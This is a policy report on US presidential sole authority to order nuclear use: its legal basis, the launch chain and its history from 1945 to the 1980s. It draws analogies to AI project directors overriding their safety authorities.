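# Presidential sole authority over nuclear launch as a precedent for leaders overriding AI safety decisions

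## What sole authority is and how a launch order is carried out

The president of the United States can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. This power, which specialists call sole authority, dates from the start of the Cold War and covers every weapon in a stockpile of nearly four thousand. It also offers a precedent for leaders overriding AI safety decisions. AI developers employ people to judge whether a system is safe enough to train further, deploy or release, and the precedent raises the question of whether one person could overrule them when they refuse.

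In this report, first use means using nuclear weapons before an adversary has used them. Retaliation means using them in reply to a nuclear attack, including one whose warheads are still in flight. A concurrence rule would require one or more named officials to agree before an order became valid. A veto is the power to stop a decision, not just to advise against it. The safety authority is the person or body in an AI project whose job is to judge whether a training run, deployment or release is safe enough. An override is a leader's decision to go ahead even though the safety authority has said no. That leader may be the project's director (its chief executive or appointed head) or its political sponsor, meaning a government or head of government that funds, licenses, commands or can compel the project.

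By these definitions, an American president faces neither a concurrence rule nor a veto. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, the president needs no agreement from military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. John F. Kennedy was unsure of this himself, and in 1962 he asked his military advisers in writing whether he could start a nuclear strike on the Communist bloc without first consulting the defence secretary or the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. The answer was yes. The story appears in *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*, a 2017 Union of Concerned Scientists brief that argues for changing the rule.

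### The legal basis

The Constitution does not mention nuclear weapons. Article II makes the president commander-in-chief and Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, so the legal argument is about where one power ends and the other begins. The Congressional Research Service treats sole authority as inherent in the commander-in-chief role. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives more weight to policy tradition, for which the constitutional role is the usual legal justification. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* also cites the Atomic Energy Act, under which the president may direct civilian agencies to deliver nuclear weapons to the Defense Department for whatever use the president "deems necessary in the interest of national defense". That wording governs the handover of weapons and barely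 addresses the order to fire them, but it leaves their purpose to the president's judgement.

Congress can change the rule if it rests on statute and habit, but may not be able to if the power comes from the Constitution. According to Brookings, most legal experts think that Congress controls the structure and equipment of the military and that the president controls tactics and custody. The line between the two is not always clear.

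Each new president either keeps the existing employment guidance, a classified document that sets out what nuclear forces must be able to do, or issues a new one. Joe Biden issued the latest in 2024, and the Defense Department told Congress that under it the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment". The Trump administration may soon replace that guidance, having announced a review of nuclear forces in March 2026. Two senior officials previewed the results in August, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). They spoke of more options for limited nuclear use and no change in declaratory policy, which is what the United States says publicly about when it would use the weapons. In that account, neither official proposed changing who decides on nuclear use.

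Accounts differ on whether the defence secretary is in the chain of command for a nuclear launch. Under federal law, orders go by default from the president to the defence secretary and then to the combatant commands, the large joint commands that direct American forces. One of them, Strategic Command, is responsible for nuclear operations. This default puts a second civilian between the president and the weapons, but the same law lets the president direct otherwise. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, argues that this exception is probably why the launch procedure skips the secretary. Blair, a missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, writes that the order goes from the president to the Pentagon war room and from there straight to the crews.

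Brookings instead says that the defence secretary "or other official" would generally verify that the order came from the president. Much of the procedure remains classified, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The difference matters less than it seems to, because verifying an order only confirms who gave it, and neither account gives the secretary a right to refuse. The country's highest-ranking officer is in a similar position. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

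### From the president to the launch crews

Most of the debate over whether a strike would be lawful or useful takes place long before anyone orders one. The president's guidance goes to the defence secretary, then to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then to military planners, who choose targets and match weapons to them. Lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict, which requires that an attack be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not do harm out of proportion to the military gain. The approved options go into the "black book", which stays near the president at all times. Lawyers have therefore reviewed the plans in advance, but nobody has reviewed the decision to carry one out on a particular day.

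When satellites detect an apparent attack, officers bring the president into an emergency conference with whichever senior advisers they can reach. Once the discussion turns to strike options, it becomes a nuclear decision conference under the deputy director for operations at the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room. The other participants can only advise the president. Warning teams compare satellite and radar data to establish whether the attack is real, the head of Strategic Command can explain the options, and the defence secretary can urge delay. Blair says the senior advisers only listen unless the president asks for their views, and that some have failed to join in time in both exercises and real events.

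No rule requires a conference if the president starts the process. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once headed Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the officers on duty would probably convene one anyway and ask what was going on. He describes their job at that moment as saying "we need more information", which stops short of refusing. The officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

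Blair was less reassured than Kehler. He thought an impulsive order would succeed, especially if it picked an existing option against an acknowledged adversary such as Russia, China or North Korea, and that the process would take a few minutes. The two men partly have different cases in mind, since Kehler is most confident about an order given when there is no crisis. Still, Kehler is predicting how good officers would behave. He calls it implausible, though possible in theory, that they would simply carry out an illegal order.

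The president next chooses an option. A military aide, typically a major or the naval equivalent, carries the black book and secure communications equipment in the "football", a briefcase weighing about 40 pounds. The aide has no say in the decision. After Jimmy Carter complained that the war plans in the book were too dense for a fast decision, planners cut them down to a short list that one of Bill Clinton's aides likened to a "Denny's breakfast menu". A president who likes none of the choices can ask Strategic Command to devise another, which lawyers and planners there, in the defence secretary's office and on the Joint Staff would then review quickly. As a result, more people would review a small improvised strike on the day than an enormous one from the book.

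To give the order, the president must answer a challenge from the command centre with a code printed on a plastic card, the "biscuit". This code, often called "the nuclear codes", proves that the speaker is the president but cannot fire anything. The officer on the other end checks only whether the answer matches, and the procedure does not require a code from a second official. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the launch system is "not designed to debate the decision".

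Once the code matches, the command centre turns the decision into an emergency action message of about 150 characters. The message specifies the strike plan and launch time, and includes codes that prove it is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Staff can send it within a minute or two, directly to submarines, missile crews and bombers, and Strategic Command receives it at the same time.

The crews open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. On a submarine, launch reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. On land, five two-officer crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew "votes" for launch by turning its keys together, and two votes are enough. Even if the other three crews refused, the missiles would launch, perhaps two minutes after the order arrived,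 and nobody could call them back.

Requiring several people to act together guards against a crew that fires without an order, but not against an unwise order, because the crews have no way to judge one. Knight-Boyle points out that officers in an underground bunker would have almost no idea why the order had come or whether an attack was under way. Blair was in that position one night in 1973, when he was on duty in Montana and the Pentagon ordered his crew to prepare to fire. Nobody in the bunker knew that Richard Nixon had gone to bed and that a group of his officials had put American forces on worldwide alert without him.

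### Retaliation and first use

The usual defence of this arrangement is speed. A missile from Russia needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and Blair set out where the time goes:

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | American satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4 to 9 | Staff reach the president and any available advisers |
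| 9 to 10 | An officer briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The president gives the order and proves identity; the Pentagon transmits |
| 20 to 27 | Crews check the message and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

By one estimate, a president under nuclear attack would have six or seven minutes to decide whether to launch. Other analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say less than ten. Missiles from submarines near the American coast could arrive in half the time land-based missiles would take. Even the members of Congress and analysts who question sole authority accept that the president would not have time to seek anyone's approval.

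The deadline applies only if the president wants to launch before the enemy's warheads land, a practice called launch on warning. The president can instead "ride out" the attack and retaliate afterwards. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher notes that current policy permits this and that it lowers the risk of retaliating against a false alarm, but means a catastrophe on American soil if the alarm is true. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the country could still strike back if the president decided hours or days later, because most American nuclear weapons are on submarines, which are very hard for an enemy to find at sea.

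Blair agreed that the submarines would survive but doubted that anyone could command them. He expected the network that carries orders to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. He considered firing on warning reckless and wanted a sturdier network instead. But if he was right about the network, waiting is a weaker option today than the Union of Concerned Scientists suggests, and the argument from speed still has some force for retaliation.

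The argument from time pressure has very little force for first use, because no warheads are in flight and the president sets the timetable. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and the Congressional Research Service finds no legal barrier to a first strike apart from the law of armed conflict. But a president who believed an enemy was about to fire might feel nearly as hurried as one watching incoming missiles on a screen, and Blair expected leaders in that position to balk at letting the adversary strike first. Still, the hurry would come from a judgement about the enemy's intentions, which a second person could usefully examine. Presidents have the same authority, and use the same card and crews, whether they have half an hour or a week to decide.

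### One decider or many

There is a serious argument for putting a dangerous decision in one place, and it goes back to Harry Truman's wish to keep any general from using the bomb on his own. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the general problem the unilateralist's curse: when several actors can each take a step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all. Suppose five well-meaning AI developers could each release a dangerous system, and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If the five merge into a single project that judges no better than any one of them, the chance falls to 10 per cent. But the risk also depends on who decides within the project. If all five former heads must agree, a dangerous release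 requires them all to make the same mistake, which is far less likely, though the most pessimistic of them can also block a harmless release. If the director alone decides, the risk depends on the director's judgement, and a safety authority that has spotted the error can only advise. The American nuclear arsenal is run like a merged project with a single director, since none of its thousands of officers can launch a weapon on their own authority but the president alone can order them to.

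## How the decision came to rest with the president alone, 1945 to 1962

Nobody designed this arrangement as a whole. In December 1962 Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister that he saw no logical reason why an American president should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. "History had given him this power," according to the record of their conversation quoted by Knight-Boyle. That history begins in 1945 with a bombing order that the president did not sign.

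### The July order and the August stop

Truman became president in April 1945 without knowing about the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build the bomb. On 25 April Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, briefed him for 45 minutes, using a 23-page report that Groves had prepared. Groves later recalled, according to the nuclear historian Wellerstein in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, that Truman kept interrupting the reading and complained that he did not like to read papers. In the report, Groves took the main decisions for granted: the United States would use the bomb once it was ready, and the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". An air unit had already trained for the job and was about to leave for its overseas base.

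The order came three months later and passed through the Army. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, the top air commanders apparently did not want to take responsibility for the first atomic attack on a city. They asked for formal authorisation from General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, who was at the Potsdam conference in Germany with Truman and Stimson. On 22 July Marshall asked his deputy in Washington, General Thomas Handy, for a draft order, and Groves wrote it. Stimson and Marshall approved it, and Handy issued it to General Carl Spaatz, the commander of the strategic air forces.

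The order to Spaatz, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*, told him to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather permitted after about 3 August. He was to drop more on the same cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff". The order cites the approval of Secretary of War Stimson and the chief of staff. It mentions the president only in a paragraph on publicity, which allows only him and Stimson to release information about the weapon. Truman did give written approval for a press statement at the end of July, after Stimson cabled him that the schedule was moving so fast that the text had to be ready by 1 August. His handwritten reply, described in Prologue Magazine, permitted the release but asked that it wait until at least 2 August, after the Potsdam conference.

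In his 1962 memoir, Groves called Truman's part "one of noninterference". If the president decided anything, Groves wrote, it was "a decision not to upset the existing plans". But in a 1963 television interview, *Groves interview Fred Freed*, he said that he had no power of decision and that the matter was one for the president. Wellerstein advises heavy scepticism about everything Groves recalled so long afterwards. The U.S. Army's official history disagrees with the memoir, stating that Truman made the decision and that "there was never any doubt of that". Truman insisted on this too in his own memoir.

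These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Truman knew the attack was coming and could have stopped it. He also backed Stimson in keeping Kyoto off the target list, which Groves still considered interference nearly twenty years later. But the surviving papers contain no order from Truman to begin the attack, and the Army did not wait for one.

Truman also probably did not understand what he was allowing. He wrote in his journal on 25 July that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors "and not women and children". Wellerstein, unlike most scholars, thinks Truman sincerely believed this. He also doubts that Truman expected two bombs within days of each other. The schedule Stimson had shown Truman covered only bombs of the design already tested in New Mexico, due about 6 and 24 August. The Hiroshima bomb was of a second, untested design, so a reader of that schedule could easily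 have expected a single attack in early August.

The bombing of Nagasaki on 9 August required no new approval because the July order already covered it. The historians Barton Bernstein and Martin Sherwin have argued that the attack could have been avoided if leaders in Washington had kept tight control over delivery instead of leaving it to Groves. Robert Maddox thinks the second bomb was necessary because Japanese hardliners could otherwise have explained away the first.

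On 10 August Groves told Marshall in a memo that a third bomb would be ready to drop in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote at the bottom: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Truman told his cabinet that day that he had ordered a stop to atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

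Japan had offered to surrender early that same morning, and Knight-Boyle thinks the offer probably influenced the order. The offer cannot fully explain why Truman singled out the atomic bomb, because he also told the cabinet that the rest of the war would continue at its present intensity until Japan accepted American terms. The generals did not assume that he had ruled out the bomb permanently. Groves kept pushing to have the next one ready, and on 13 August two officers discussed by telephone how further bombs might support an invasion.

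Under the July order, the military would keep dropping bombs as they became available unless somebody intervened. Marshall's note changed this by requiring Truman's authorization for any further bomb, so presidential control of nuclear weapons started as a power to withhold them.

### Who should hold the bombs

Marshall's note applied only to one bomb in one war. A year later Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which took the whole programme, including custody of the weapons, away from the Army and gave it to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members the president appointed. That November Truman stated that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atomic bomb".

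The Act gave the president control over the transfer of weapons to the military but, as Knight-Boyle points out, did not require his approval for each use of a bomb the military already had. Coded locks were still years away, so anyone who had a weapon could set it off. The president's only physical control was to keep the bombs in civilian hands, which was manageable while the stockpile was tiny, with nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947.

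The military wanted custody of the atomic bombs back. After the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948, James Forrestal, the defence secretary, who thought an atomic war with the Soviets was inevitable, pressed for the transfer. Truman told him on 15 July that he meant to make the decision to use the bomb himself and did not intend to let "some dashing lieutenant colonel" choose when to drop one. Six days later he heard the case from defence officials and the Atomic Energy Commission, and refused again. He told them that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", that it wiped out women, children and unarmed people, and that the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon.

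### From restraint to speed

William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina write in *The Button* that the original case for presidential control of nuclear weapons "had nothing to do with the need to use them quickly". This is a fair account of Truman's motives, but others in his government were thinking about speed before the custody dispute came to a head.

In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, asked for a formal study of atomic warfare. His request appears in the entry on *NSC-30, “United States Policy on Atomic Warfare”* in The President and the Bomb, an online collection of documents. Royall wrote that the Joint Chiefs might use the weapon on their own initiative, or that the government might reserve the decision to the president or "some other agent". He wanted the matter settled so that there would be "no delay in acting" if an enemy attacked suddenly.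 Royall regarded the question as open even though Truman had announced eighteen months earlier that the law gave the decision to him alone.

Edmund Gullion, a State Department official, thought the authority could lie only with the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs. He added that studies could clear the way for prompt decisions. Gullion evidently saw no conflict between involving several people and deciding promptly, and in 1948 there was none. Strategic Air Command, the bomber force, expected to need 40 to 45 days to prepare for war, and its commander said that a single bomber might need up to five days to take off. Hours of argument among senior officials would have made no difference to that timetable. Royall had a good reason for wanting the government to name the decider in advance, but it applied equally well to naming a group.

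The study he asked for became NSC-30, whose conclusions the National Security Council adopted in September 1948. They left the decision on using atomic weapons to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". The conclusions set no criteria for that decision and did not require the president to consult anyone.

The reasoning in the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* (NSC-30) has little in common with Truman's remarks to Forrestal. Truman was using his authority that summer to keep bombs away from the generals, while NSC-30 wrote it into policy to keep every option open. The paper argued that it was imprudent to require or forbid the use of any weapon before anyone knew what the next war would look like, and that the Soviets should have no reason at all to suspect that the United States might hold back. It called it "dangerously delusive"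 to think of adopting limits unilaterally until there was effective international control of atomic energy. It therefore recommended against deciding beforehand whether, when or in what circumstances to use the bomb, which left the decision to the president's judgement at the time.

Two State Department officials who commented on the draft saw that this judgement might come under strain. One, Hickerson, warned that incomplete planning and information could force the president into a rash decision on "a very few hours' notice". The other, Allen (1948), expected in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs* that public opinion might compel the use of atomic weapons "even if the chief executive were inclined against it", because Americans would not accept casualties that a shorter war could prevent. Truman saw the president as a restraint on the generals, but Allen thought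 voters might push towards using the weapons, against a president who had no colleague whose refusal he could point to.

The argument from speed became stronger during the 1950s. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949, and by 1957 Strategic Air Command had cut its preparation time from weeks to two hours. The Air Force then began to deploy solid-fuelled missiles, which could be launched even faster. Consultation would have caused no harmful delay in 1948, but it could now use up much of the time available to respond to an attack.

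Meanwhile, Truman's original safeguard was disappearing. In May 1953 the acting secretaries of state and defence agreed to recommend to President Eisenhower that custody of all completed weapons pass to the Defense Department, according to a memorandum of the National Security Council (1953). The council's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* gave a special committee, which included both secretaries and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the function of advising the president on use. Kos's *A Sobering Duty*, a study of each president's experience with nuclear command, found that later presidents consulted their advisers but did not always take the advice.

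The rule that Truman had used to restrain his generals thus gained a second defence, though the rule itself had not changed. But to stop the lieutenant colonel, the government only had to make him get permission from someone above him. A rule requiring both the president and one other civilian to agree would have stopped him equally well. The older defence therefore explains no better than the argument from speed why one person should be able to begin a nuclear war unaided. Truman's rule restrained the officers but left the president unchecked. Similarly, an AI company that forbids its engineers to release a model without the director's approval protects itself only against the engineers.

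### What became of the allies' consent

For part of this period, the president needed, on paper, the British government's agreement to use atomic weapons. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither country would use atomic weapons against the other, or against a third party "without each other's consent". This was a concurrence rule in the terms used here, and it gave Britain a veto over both American first use and retaliation.

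Knight-Boyle writes that the 1946 Act voided the agreement because it effectively ended atomic cooperation between the United States and Britain. American diplomats at the time evidently thought that the clause requiring British consent to the bomb's use was still in force. In a State Department record of talks in December 1950, Robert Lovett, who had been under secretary of state when the clause came up for renegotiation, said that members of Congress, particularly Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper, had been very disturbed by it and had strongly urged its removal. Negotiations began at the end of 1947, with ending the consent requirement as a main objective. On 7 January 1948 the two governments and Canada agreed to the Modus Vivendi, which ended the commitment. So when Truman declared in 1946 that only the president could authorise the bomb's use, he was still formally required to ask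 for Britain's consent. NSC-30 followed eight months after that requirement ended.

Britain's veto over the use of the atomic bomb ended with an informal, interim arrangement that officials had deliberately kept from being a treaty. The State Department's lawyers had advised that an arrangement of this kind did not need the Senate's approval. Notes in the department's files for presenting it to members of Congress describe it as the minutes of a committee meeting.

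The British soon had reason to miss it. After the Korean War began in 1950, the US Air Force started delivering B-29 bombers and the casings of atomic bombs to Britain. In November Truman told a press conference that the use of the bomb in Korea was under "active consideration". Clement Attlee, the prime minister, flew to Washington and tried to get a written promise of consultation, but Truman repeatedly refused. The communiqué of 8 December recorded only Truman's hope that the world would never need the bomb, and his "desire" to keep Attlee informed of developments that might lead to its use. This did not oblige him to consult Attlee, so he could have ordered an attack over Attlee's objections, or before Attlee had heard of it, without breaking his word.

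An April 1951 State Department paper, which Knight-Boyle quotes, reported unanimous agreement within the government that the president's authority should be "in no way limited by commitments to others". It also stated that the decision was his by statute, so Truman's generous reading of the 1946 Act had become an official premise.

Britain did better when it bargained over the use of its own territory. A 1952 formula made the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency "a matter of joint decision". But the two governments were to decide "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time", and Knight-Boyle reads those words as an escape clause. A president who judged that the circumstances left no room for a joint decision could order the bombers to take off without one. The formula also did not cover bombers that flew from anywhere else.

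In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and new American nuclear systems were arriving in Britain. The British pressed again, and this time Eisenhower agreed to procedures for reaching a joint decision, set out in the Murphy-Dean agreement of June 1958. Both sides would take "every possible step" to consult before use, again depending on the "circumstances at the time". This was a firmer promise than Attlee had obtained, because officials now had a process to follow and a president who skipped it would have to explain why, but he could still skip it if he concluded that consultation was not possible.

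The last of these promises went to the whole NATO alliance. In the Athens Guidelines of 1962, the United States and Britain declared that they intended to consult the alliance's council about the use of nuclear weapons "if time permits". By then Britain had its own bomb and was offering other countries the same kind of qualified promise it had received. The qualification is reasonable for an alliance under missile attack, since no council could debate in the minutes available. But it lets the government that wants to act decide whether there is time. The obligation is also only to consult, so even with weeks to spare, a president could proceed over the objections of all fourteen other members.

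British influence over American nuclear use rose and fell with what Britain could offer the United States. Britain held a veto while the two countries were wartime partners in building the bomb, but lost it once the United States had a working arsenal and senators resented the veto. Britain regained some say when the US Air Force needed British airfields, and the terms improved as more American weapons arrived. One alliance's record does not prove that every such promise must fail. But a country that joined an AI project in return for a vote on deployment would have reason to ask why the leading partner would honour that vote once it no longer needed the country's chips, data centres or researchers.

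## Controls on everyone below the president, 1953 to 1985

Thousands of people in the American forces handled nuclear weapons. The government needed these people and their weapons to carry out the president's order whenever it came, and it needed to prevent any other detonation, whether through accident, theft or an officer acting alone. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who once worked for the National Security Council, calls this the problem of always and never. Most measures that help with one of these goals make the other harder to meet. A bomb locked in a vault with its core removed is very unlikely to explode by mistake, but it is useless if the only person with the key is dead.

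Truman's custody rules put preventing unauthorised or accidental use ahead of keeping bombs ready. In Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), a radio documentary, Wellerstein explains that early bombs opened at the front so that the nuclear core could be inserted shortly before use. Civilians kept the cores in their own vaults, and their guards had orders to shoot anyone who tried to take one without the president's authorisation. Separate custody became impossible once designers made smaller bombs with the core fixed to the explosives around it, because anyone who had the bomb also had the core. Accidents were also a danger. According to Kos, the Defense Department counts 32 accidents since the start of the Cold War in which the United States accidentally launched, fired, detonated or lost a nuclear weapon.

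### Permission in advance

Eisenhower worried more that US forces would be unable to use nuclear weapons when needed. In the mid-1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send a nuclear order to its forces, so a Soviet strike that killed the president or cut his communications might have left nobody able to authorise a reply. He responded with predelegation, giving subordinates permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. In February 1956, Knight-Boyle writes, he asked the National Security Council whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use every weapon at hand. Two months later Eisenhower let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory, and in May 1957 he approved a broader authorisation.

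Officials then spent more than two years turning the permission into instructions, while Eisenhower kept tightening the wording. Burr (2001) published the instructions in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. The permission went to the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command, among others. These commanders could use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked the United States with them, or made a major attack on large American forces elsewhere, but only if there was no time or means to reach the president. The permission lapsed as soon as they could reach him.

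Eisenhower said in 1958 that delegating the decision to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". According to the National Security Archive, even the general commanding an American army in Europe could not receive the authority without the president's specific approval. Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

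Despite this care, the instructions left a large gap. Apart from a reference to missiles, they did not distinguish a nuclear attack on American forces overseas from a conventional one. Burr points out that if Soviet-bloc troops had overrun the Americans in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander, a general, could have ordered the first use of nuclear weapons. Kennedy left the instructions in force even though McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president.

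From 1957 to 1968, another set of standing orders, code-named Furtherance, provided for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with Lyndon Johnson recommended changing the orders. He agreed, and told commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

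Better warning and communications helped later presidents withdraw the remaining permissions. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that the risks had come to outweigh the benefits. Knight-Boyle dates the end of the last formal authority, which covered low-yield weapons for air defence, to 1992. But when the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* made the policy public in 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that parts of it still existed.

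In this history, presidents shared the decision to use nuclear weapons only through predelegation, which gave six or seven commanders the power to start a nuclear war in an emergency. This could only make nuclear war more likely, because it let more people start one without letting any of them stop the president from doing so.

### Two officers and a coded lock

The Kennedy administration shifted the priority back towards preventing unauthorised use. It began vetting everyone who worked on or near nuclear weapons, and introduced a two-person rule that barred anyone from being alone with one. In the missile bunkers, the two officers decoded each order separately before turning their keys, and both wore sidearms in case one tried to force the other. The rule protects against a lone officer who has lost his mind or changed sides. It also makes it less certain that a valid order will be carried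 out, because one dead or unwilling officer can stop a crew from firing.

Blair told the journalist Ron Rosenbaum that as a launch officer he had worked out a way around the rule that would have let him fire a large number of missiles without authorisation. Rosenbaum's Slate article *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) gives the number as 200 in one passage and 150 in another.

Kennedy also worried about weapons on allied soil. Wellerstein gives the example of a base in Turkey where a couple of Americans guarded nuclear missiles and held the keys. If Turkey had wanted to become a nuclear power, its soldiers needed only to overpower the guards. The solution was the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone higher up releases the code. A thief, an ally or a rebellious commander who seized a locked weapon could not fire it. The first versions were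 simple combination locks. Kennedy said the locks would also protect against an "individual psychotic" and against American troops under the strain of combat.

Kos dates Kennedy's directive to eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. But the *Document Library* of The President and the Bomb lists the memorandum on locks for weapons in NATO under June 1962, four months before the crisis. If the earlier date is right, the crisis did not prompt the locks, and the worry about allied bases explains them better.

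A locked weapon cannot be fired if the code fails to arrive, and the armed forces did not always accept that risk. The code switches for the Minuteman, the main land-based missile, were set to eight zeros "under normal conditions", according to the 1973 operating manual, which Blair quotes in a paper hosted by Princeton University. The Air Force has denied that eight zeros was ever the launch code, and the manual's wording alone does not settle the matter, because the switches could have been left at zero while the code was something else. The evidence is clearer for submarines. Knight-Boyle writes that until 1997 their crews were technically able to fire without an outside code if they lost contact with the government.

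None of these measures checks the president, because they all test whether an order came from the right place, and an order from the president always does. The locks even increased the president's practical power. Truman had to keep the bombs away from soldiers, but with locks on the weapons, a president could spread them around the world and still be confident that nobody would use them without permission. The government could have split the code between the president and a second official, which would have enforced a concurrence rule just as reliably, but it chose to let the president's order alone release the code.

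### Major Hering's question

One officer noticed that the precautions did not apply to the president. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training in California to launch Minuteman missiles. He told Radiolab that he was "very satisfied with the checks and balances at the crew member level". But when the class discussed pre-emptive strikes, he realised that nobody had mentioned checks on the person who gave the order. After the lesson he asked the instructor about this, and was told to put the question in writing.

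Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* gives the famous version of Hering's question, which was how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". Hering raised broader concerns in the letter, which he read aloud to Radiolab. He wrote that he might someday have to launch because of "an invalid, unlawful order", and that he would have to put blind faith in one man's judgement, which could depend on health, personality and politics. He also wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, though with "a conflict of conscience".

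The Air Force pulled Hering out of training about six days before graduation. His superiors told him to have more faith in the country's leaders and said he had no need to know the answer. By his account, a military judge offered to tear up the question so everyone could forget it. Hering kept asking, and wrote to members of Congress and the president. When he requested a transfer to other duties, the Air Force instead withheld his promotion to lieutenant colonel, stopped him flying, declared him permanently unfit for work with nuclear weapons and took away his security clearance. A board of inquiry rejected his case. After two years of appeals, the Air Force retired him, and he became a long-haul truck driver.

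The head of Strategic Air Command remembered the case differently. He said Hering had repeatedly promised to turn his key but had attached a condition each time, such as having to believe that the order was legal or that the launch was morally necessary. Hering flatly denied saying this.

The general's worry was reasonable, though he was wrong about Hering. Deterrence depends on an adversary believing that the crews will fire, and crews underground are the wrong people to hold individual vetoes because they are in no position to judge an order. But Hering had not asked for a veto. He assumed there was a check near the president and wanted somebody to confirm it. More than forty years later, William Perry, the former defence secretary, answered him on the same programme, saying that no such check existed.

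Hering's case also weakens Kehler's assurance that officers would question a suspicious order and refuse an illegal one. The Air Force treated a trainee's question about lawful orders as a sign that it could not trust him with the weapons. This is one old case, and the two sides disagree about what he said. Still, any officer who heard about it had reason to think that voicing a doubt could end a career.

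### Schlesinger's instruction

Within about a year of Hering's question, the defence secretary apparently had similar doubts. In the summer of 1974, Watergate was ending Nixon's presidency, and he was drinking and under great strain. Nixon told visitors he could go into the next room, pick up a telephone and cause tens of millions of deaths within half an hour. Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon* suggests he was probably describing the burden of the office, not making a threat.

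James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, reportedly told the military to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the president, but the evidence is thin. Slate says only that Schlesinger "was reported" to have sent word down the chain of command that anyone who received "unusual orders" should double-check them with him. Kos states the story as fact, but in her version officers were to halt any emergency order from the president unless Schlesinger or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, knew of it. Neither account reproduces a written instruction. An official giving such an instruction would have had good reason not to write it down, so the absence of a document does not disprove the story, but the exact words are uncertain.

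The legality of Schlesinger's instruction depends partly on its wording. If he asked only to be told about unusual orders, he was probably within his authority. A Defense Department directive that one of his successors cited in 1981 put the defence secretary in the chain of command. If the same rule applied in 1974, he could expect to know about orders passing through his office. But if he told officers not to act until he agreed, he was claiming a veto that no law gave him and that he, as a subordinate of the president, could not create by asking other subordinates to wait. Kos concludes that he had no legal authority to enforce his instruction.

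The officers' duty to refuse illegal orders did not cover orders that were merely unusual or foolish, so an officer who held back a lawful order until Schlesinger approved it would have been disobeying the commander-in-chief. Nixon could also have dismissed Schlesinger or bypassed him. If a safety chief at an AI company privately asked engineers to clear strange release orders with her, the director could likewise call it insubordination, and the engineers would have no rule to cite in their defense.

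Improvised authority can also fail when several people claim it. When a gunman shot Reagan in March 1981, the vice president was in Texas. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, ordered bomber crews to stay close to their aircraft, and Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, argued with him over it. Haig then told reporters that he was in charge at the White House and misstated the order of succession. The next day, Weinberger had the directive on the chain of command sent over. If a nuclear decision had come up on the afternoon of the shooting, the commanders might have had to work out which of the two men to believe.

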